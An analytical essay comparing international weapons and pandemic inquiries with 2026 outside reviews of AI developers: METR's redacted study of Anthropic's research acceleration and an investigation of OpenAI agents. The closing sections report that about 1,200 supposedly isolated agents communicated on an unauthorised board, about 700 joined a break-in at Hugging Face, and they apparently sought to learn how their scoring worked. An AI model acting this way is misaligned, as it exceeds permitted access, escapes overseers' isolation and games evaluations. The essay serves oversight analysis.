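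The Investigation and Identification Team reexamined the question and reported in January 2023. It considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified, and it described chemical traces it considered characteristic of concentrated chlorine gas. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to deny the attack.

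The OPCW now has much the better case on the science, but the complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. The 2020 inquiry investigated the leaks without assessing whether the dissenters were right, and the 2023 report came from the organisation they had accused. The OPCW could have published their objections with its answers in 2019, as the Health Effects Institute did with the researchers whose work it re-examined. The public would then have seen both together, instead of learning of the dissent through leaks that Syria and Russia could present as proof of a cover-up.

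### Staff, samples and the right to report obstruction

| Body | Who employed the investigators? | Who held the evidence? | Could it report obstruction in its own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Mostly their own governments | UNSCOM, often with help from governments' laboratories | Yes |
| UNMOVIC | The UN | UNMOVIC, for its own samples | Yes, and it had to do so immediately |
| WHO joint study | Various institutions, half of them Chinese | Chinese institutions | Only in a text both halves accepted |
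| SAGO | Various institutions, but members served as individuals | Chinese institutions | Yes |
| OPCW in Douma | The OPCW | The OPCW for its samples, Syria for the cylinders | Yes |

An inspector on a UN contract may still sympathise with his own country, but his government cannot recall him for asking awkward questions, and he risks his job if he reports to anyone but the UN. An evaluator who joins a developer's team on loan from a partner company would be in the same position as UNSCOM's colonel.

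The two cylinders from Douma show why custody matters. The OPCW had tagged them, but Syria kept them and moved them to a military site without the organisation's permission. In 2021 Syria informed the OPCW that an air strike on the site had destroyed both. The OPCW protected its laboratory samples better by dividing each one and sending the parts to separate accredited laboratories, so that no single government could lose or alter the whole sample.

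In early 2020, Chinese researchers collected swabs at the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. China kept the samples, and foreign scientists did not see much of the genetic data until it briefly appeared in an international database in early 2023. The data showed DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the same places as the virus itself. This did not prove that the animals had been infected, but it would have been useful to know three years earlier. To protect against a similar delay after an AI incident, someone other than the developer would hold a sealed copy of the logs and the model.

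When an arbiter reports obstruction, readers can easily overestimate how strongly it points to guilt. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is guilty, and that a guilty state would refuse access 95% of the time. If an innocent but secretive state would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 34%. If an innocent state would refuse just 20% of the time, the chance rises to 67%.

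Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed nearly all its weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted to preserve his scientists' expertise, limit foreign intrusion, avoid losing face and look strong to his enemies. Many governments took his behaviour as proof of hidden stockpiles. China, too, might have withheld records out of embarrassment or habit. A developer that withholds files from an evaluator may be protecting a trade secret, so the arbiter should report the refusal, describe what is missing and leave the question open.

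### Two international panels on AI

The governments that support the International AI Safety Report do not have to agree on its text. Britain commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. About thirty governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them more reason to accept the result but also a chance to weaken it.

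The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals and disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Neither panel can enter a developer's offices or demand its records, so both depend on what companies and researchers choose to share.

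## Two AI disputes put to outside arbiters in 2026

Unlike the two international panels, private arbiters got into developers' offices in 2026, but only because the developers chose to let them in. METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had been doing when they broke into Hugging Face. METR worked without a fee.

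### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) These measures are costly, so the company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold.

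Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less certain. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

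"Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but it gives readers the wrong idea. If the estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be almost an even chance that the real figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which lowers that chance, but the chance is still not small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

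METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence published since the model's release suggested it could not automate research in key fields. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, a change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), and the argument had shifted to the partial speed-up that METR had said was missing.

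### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks in total. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, measures of its training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and records of how much code its employees and AI agents produced. METR also interviewed key staff about fifteen times. The two sides agreed on the scope of these interviews in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused in a few cases to supply information it considered too sensitive, but overall it shared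 more than METR had expected.

Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR saw sample tasks and answers and could check how Anthropic interpreted the test scores, but it did not rerun the tests, so the study had nothing like the backchecks in Gujarat. Anthropic would have had to falsify a good deal of consistent data to mislead METR about the trend, which makes deception unlikely, but METR could not rule it out.

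Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, doing some of the analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring how AI speeds up research. Like the crash investigators who borrow a manufacturer's engineers, METR needed help from people whose employer had an interest in the result, but it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

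### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR drew a line through the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that it was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before. At that ratio, a score that had been rising by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

The 95% confidence interval around the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume how difficult the test tasks were. Different assumptions about difficulty gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The interval alone therefore makes the measurement look more precise than it is.

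METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence the public cannot see. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project accepted this conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreements without explaining what the others believed. METR's staff had also disagreed in public before the study was over. Anthropic had claimed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and in July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this meant for research. He argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more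 than doubled what a researcher could produce. He warned that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

The estimates in circulation by November measured different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | How much more productive staff felt with Anthropic's best internal model than without AI | Informal staff polls, October |
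| More than 2 times | A researcher's output with coding agents, compared with output without them | Kwa, July |
| Just under 2 times | The speed of research, compared with its speed without AI | Anthropic's private report, August |
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | METR, November |
| 1.7 times | The same growth, without the newest unreleased models | Anthropic's technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model |
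| 1.4 times | Growth in test scores when models from all developers count | METR, November |

The staff polls are the weakest evidence. Employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the results very little weight. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still wait as long as before for the training run. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate of 12 was double the one staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that the value of their work had changed by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR's *Featured Research* gives reasons to doubt that estimate too.

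METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders could not have calculated 1.9 from released models. However, 1.7 lies well within METR's range.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offered two explanations for why the speed-up looks smaller when all developers' models are included. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have understated their abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the comparison with the company's own past exaggerates the speed-up. For example, if accurate scores would have shown the index rising by 13 points a year before October 2025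 instead of 10, a later rise of 19 would be an acceleration of about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a different objection and also arrived at about 1.4. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs often bring a single jump in ability. If such a jump explains part of the steeper line, the underlying pace has risen less. METR had data on newer, unreleased models that the public did not have, and this data made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

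Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left in, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot answer him without seeing that evidence. A critic who shows that the published evidence is weak still cannot tell whether the conclusion is wrong. Outsiders can use public data to check the comparison with other developers, and Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, did so. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced.

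The finding also surprised people who might have been expected to welcome it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. These calmer forecasts are some evidence against the suspicion that these groups look for reasons to be alarmed. Kwa's argument from July weakens that evidence, since at least one person at METR had already concluded that AI was making a very large difference at Anthropic.

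### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

METR published its review of the August report on the same day as its study of acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two judgments are consistent because the threshold concerns how quickly AI is changing research, while the risk depends on what the models can do. A company's research could move twice as fast while its AI still worked mainly as an assistant. Staff told METR that this was the case at Anthropic, although they also described early signs of models doing more on their own. An early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the danger is still low, so Anthropic could not cite the low risk as evidence that it was below the threshold.

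METR's estimate does not show whether AI had doubled the pace, because it compares 2026 with an earlier period and includes every cause of the change. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not one of those causes. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It guessed that AI's share was about 80%, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

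If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the company would be moving at 1.2 without AI. By this rough calculation, AI makes its research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold if the threshold requires that comparison. For AI to double the pace while accounting for the same share of the increase, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, which is still within the range METR said would not surprise it. The calculation probably understates AI's effect, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

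METR's word "plausible" was therefore a fair description of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague who had read the report but said other people had done the investigation, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic then settled much of the dispute itself. According to Rodriguez, the company said in the latest filing for its share sale that it has crossed its threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Its public position thus moved from "not yet" to "yes" in about three months, and METR's warning was closer to that new position than the public August report had been. The filing does not prove that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

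The filing describes Anthropic as still evaluating the implications and does not say what the company will do. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace, its position under its safety policy and new security measures. That report will need to be specific about dates, because METR's review appeared 113 days after the models it judged. At the speed METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months. It had also finished training two more models by then.

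### What Anthropic removed, and under which right

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both of METR's November reports. In a study based on confidential data, that covers almost all the evidence. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. October's embedded arrangement is separate and lets Anthropic remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that the METR study began well before that arrangement.

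METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left its main conclusions about risk alone but took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, including:

- a detailed description of the data METR had received;
- the analysis of what might hold back further progress;
- most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration;
- details that would have let METR give more precise estimates of the acceleration.

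The second item may be the greatest loss. METR saw no significant limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. For anyone deciding how quickly to regulate AI, this finding matters most, and readers cannot see what changed METR's mind or how close it came to the opposite view.

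METR did include a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It warned that some of the removed material was difficult to describe without revealing it. The table shows where the gaps are, but not whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions and said the company was still weighing the trade-off. He also argued that the details would help other developers go faster. That argument is strongest for the techniques behind the acceleration, which a competitor could copy, and weaker for estimates of how large the acceleration was. An estimate broken down by type of research might show competitors where to look, but a better overall estimate would give them little to copy.

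Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepted them in exchange for the report and praised Anthropic for allowing the study. He also repeated a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators with the full report could check METR's reasoning without publishing the techniques. Brinsa's complaint is partly about delay. He argues that if a model helps to build its successor, outsiders need to act in the months between an advance inside the company and its disclosure.

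*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review of the same August report, examined the risk that models might work against the company. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but it did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. They had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, so it probably contained fewer secrets. The acceleration study went much deeper into the company, and Anthropic removed much more of it. A company that redacts nothing from a shallow review can therefore still use the same right to withhold most of the evidence in a deeper one.

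### An assessment just before a share sale

Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR examined it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would raise up to $64.4 billion for Anthropic and its selling shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer by the fourth day of the company's presentations to them, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

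It is unclear which verdict would have suited the company. A finding that it had passed its own danger threshold could bring new costs and attract regulators, but investors might pay more for a developer whose AI was already speeding up its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve this. On that reading, METR's estimate was both a criticism of the company and good publicity for it.

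The redactions also protected Anthropic's lead, which investors were paying for and which would be worth less if competitors learned how the company had doubled its pace. McCandlish was open about this commercial reason, and his safety reason may be sincere. Since both reasons favored redaction, the redactions don't show which mattered more.

The share sale probably also made Anthropic more candid about its threshold. Investors can sue an American company that misleads them in a share prospectus, so it has a strong reason to admit anything they might later accuse it of hiding. Anthropic's list of risks runs to 97 pages, partly to protect the company. Still, Anthropic made the admission in a document that exposed it to liability in a way the August risk report had not. METR had no comparable way to make Anthropic answer.

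### The investigation at OpenAI

On 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The dispute was over how the agents had worked together and what their goals were, not over who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' records, a commercial interest in how people interpreted them and the power to decide who else could read them.

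The company under investigation let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR lists the inquiry among its risk assessments, for which it accepts no payment. It calls the inquiry a "partnership", a term it also uses for tests of unreleased models. The term is accurate because the investigators could not have done the work without the company.

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

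METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Stealing the answers had been an obvious explanation, because the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. A developer can protect the answers by storing them somewhere else, but that is not enough to prevent another attack if agents are trying to learn how they will be judged, because any system that might contain information about the scoring becomes a target.

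It also affects how far the finding applies. An agent that steals answers is cheating on one test, but an interest in how its work is scored could appear in any scored task, including ordinary commercial work. The inquiry gave OpenAI and other developers a reason to check whether agents behave this way outside the test, but it did not show that they would.

### What the investigators could not check

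The investigators' account depends on records that OpenAI supplied. The gaps they spotted in the transcripts are good evidence that they did not simply accept what they were given. But an investigator usually notices a gap because something else refers to the missing part, such as a message that mentions a plan found nowhere in the files. If a whole conversation and every reference to it were missing, the investigators would not know to ask for it. There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything on purpose, but a company can also lose or overlook records.

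The amount of material was a further problem. If all three researchers had spent all six of their days on site reading the 70,000 messages and files, eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which is good enough for finding a pattern that appears in thousands of messages, since people can check a sample, but much less reliable for rare events. If only five of the 70,000 messages revealed a different motive, a researcher who read 1,000 random messages would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of them.

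Motive is especially hard to establish in this way. The best evidence is what the agents wrote to each other and in their reasoning, and both may be incomplete accounts of why they acted. An agent may also join an attack because others suggested it, without sharing the purpose of those who started it. METR's cautious wording, that the attack "seemed" mainly to have this purpose, suits this evidence. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable, because another team with the same records could repeat them.

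Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and comparing them with OpenAI's logs would be a useful check on the logged activity on Hugging Face's systems. The comparison could not establish the motive, because OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. A second team would need OpenAI's permission to read them, just as the first did.

OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation. The dismissals did not change the published findings, but a future team may find it harder to get the same help if employees believe they could be fired for talking to investigators.

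The Anthropic study was clearer about what was missing, because METR could state that the company had removed most of the best evidence and could list the affected findings. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators' own wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders influenced some of the editing. They disclosed this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if the investigators had not depended on developers for future invitations.

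METR labels three of its assessments as having had no company involvement, all of them tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download many of those developers' models, so METR did not need to ask. It could not have studied Anthropic's pace of research or the messages between OpenAI's agents without the companies' help, because those records exist only inside the companies. If either company had refused access, METR could have published its suspicions, but Anthropic's public claim would have remained "not yet by a factor of 2", and the only detailed account of the agents' motives would have been OpenAI's own.
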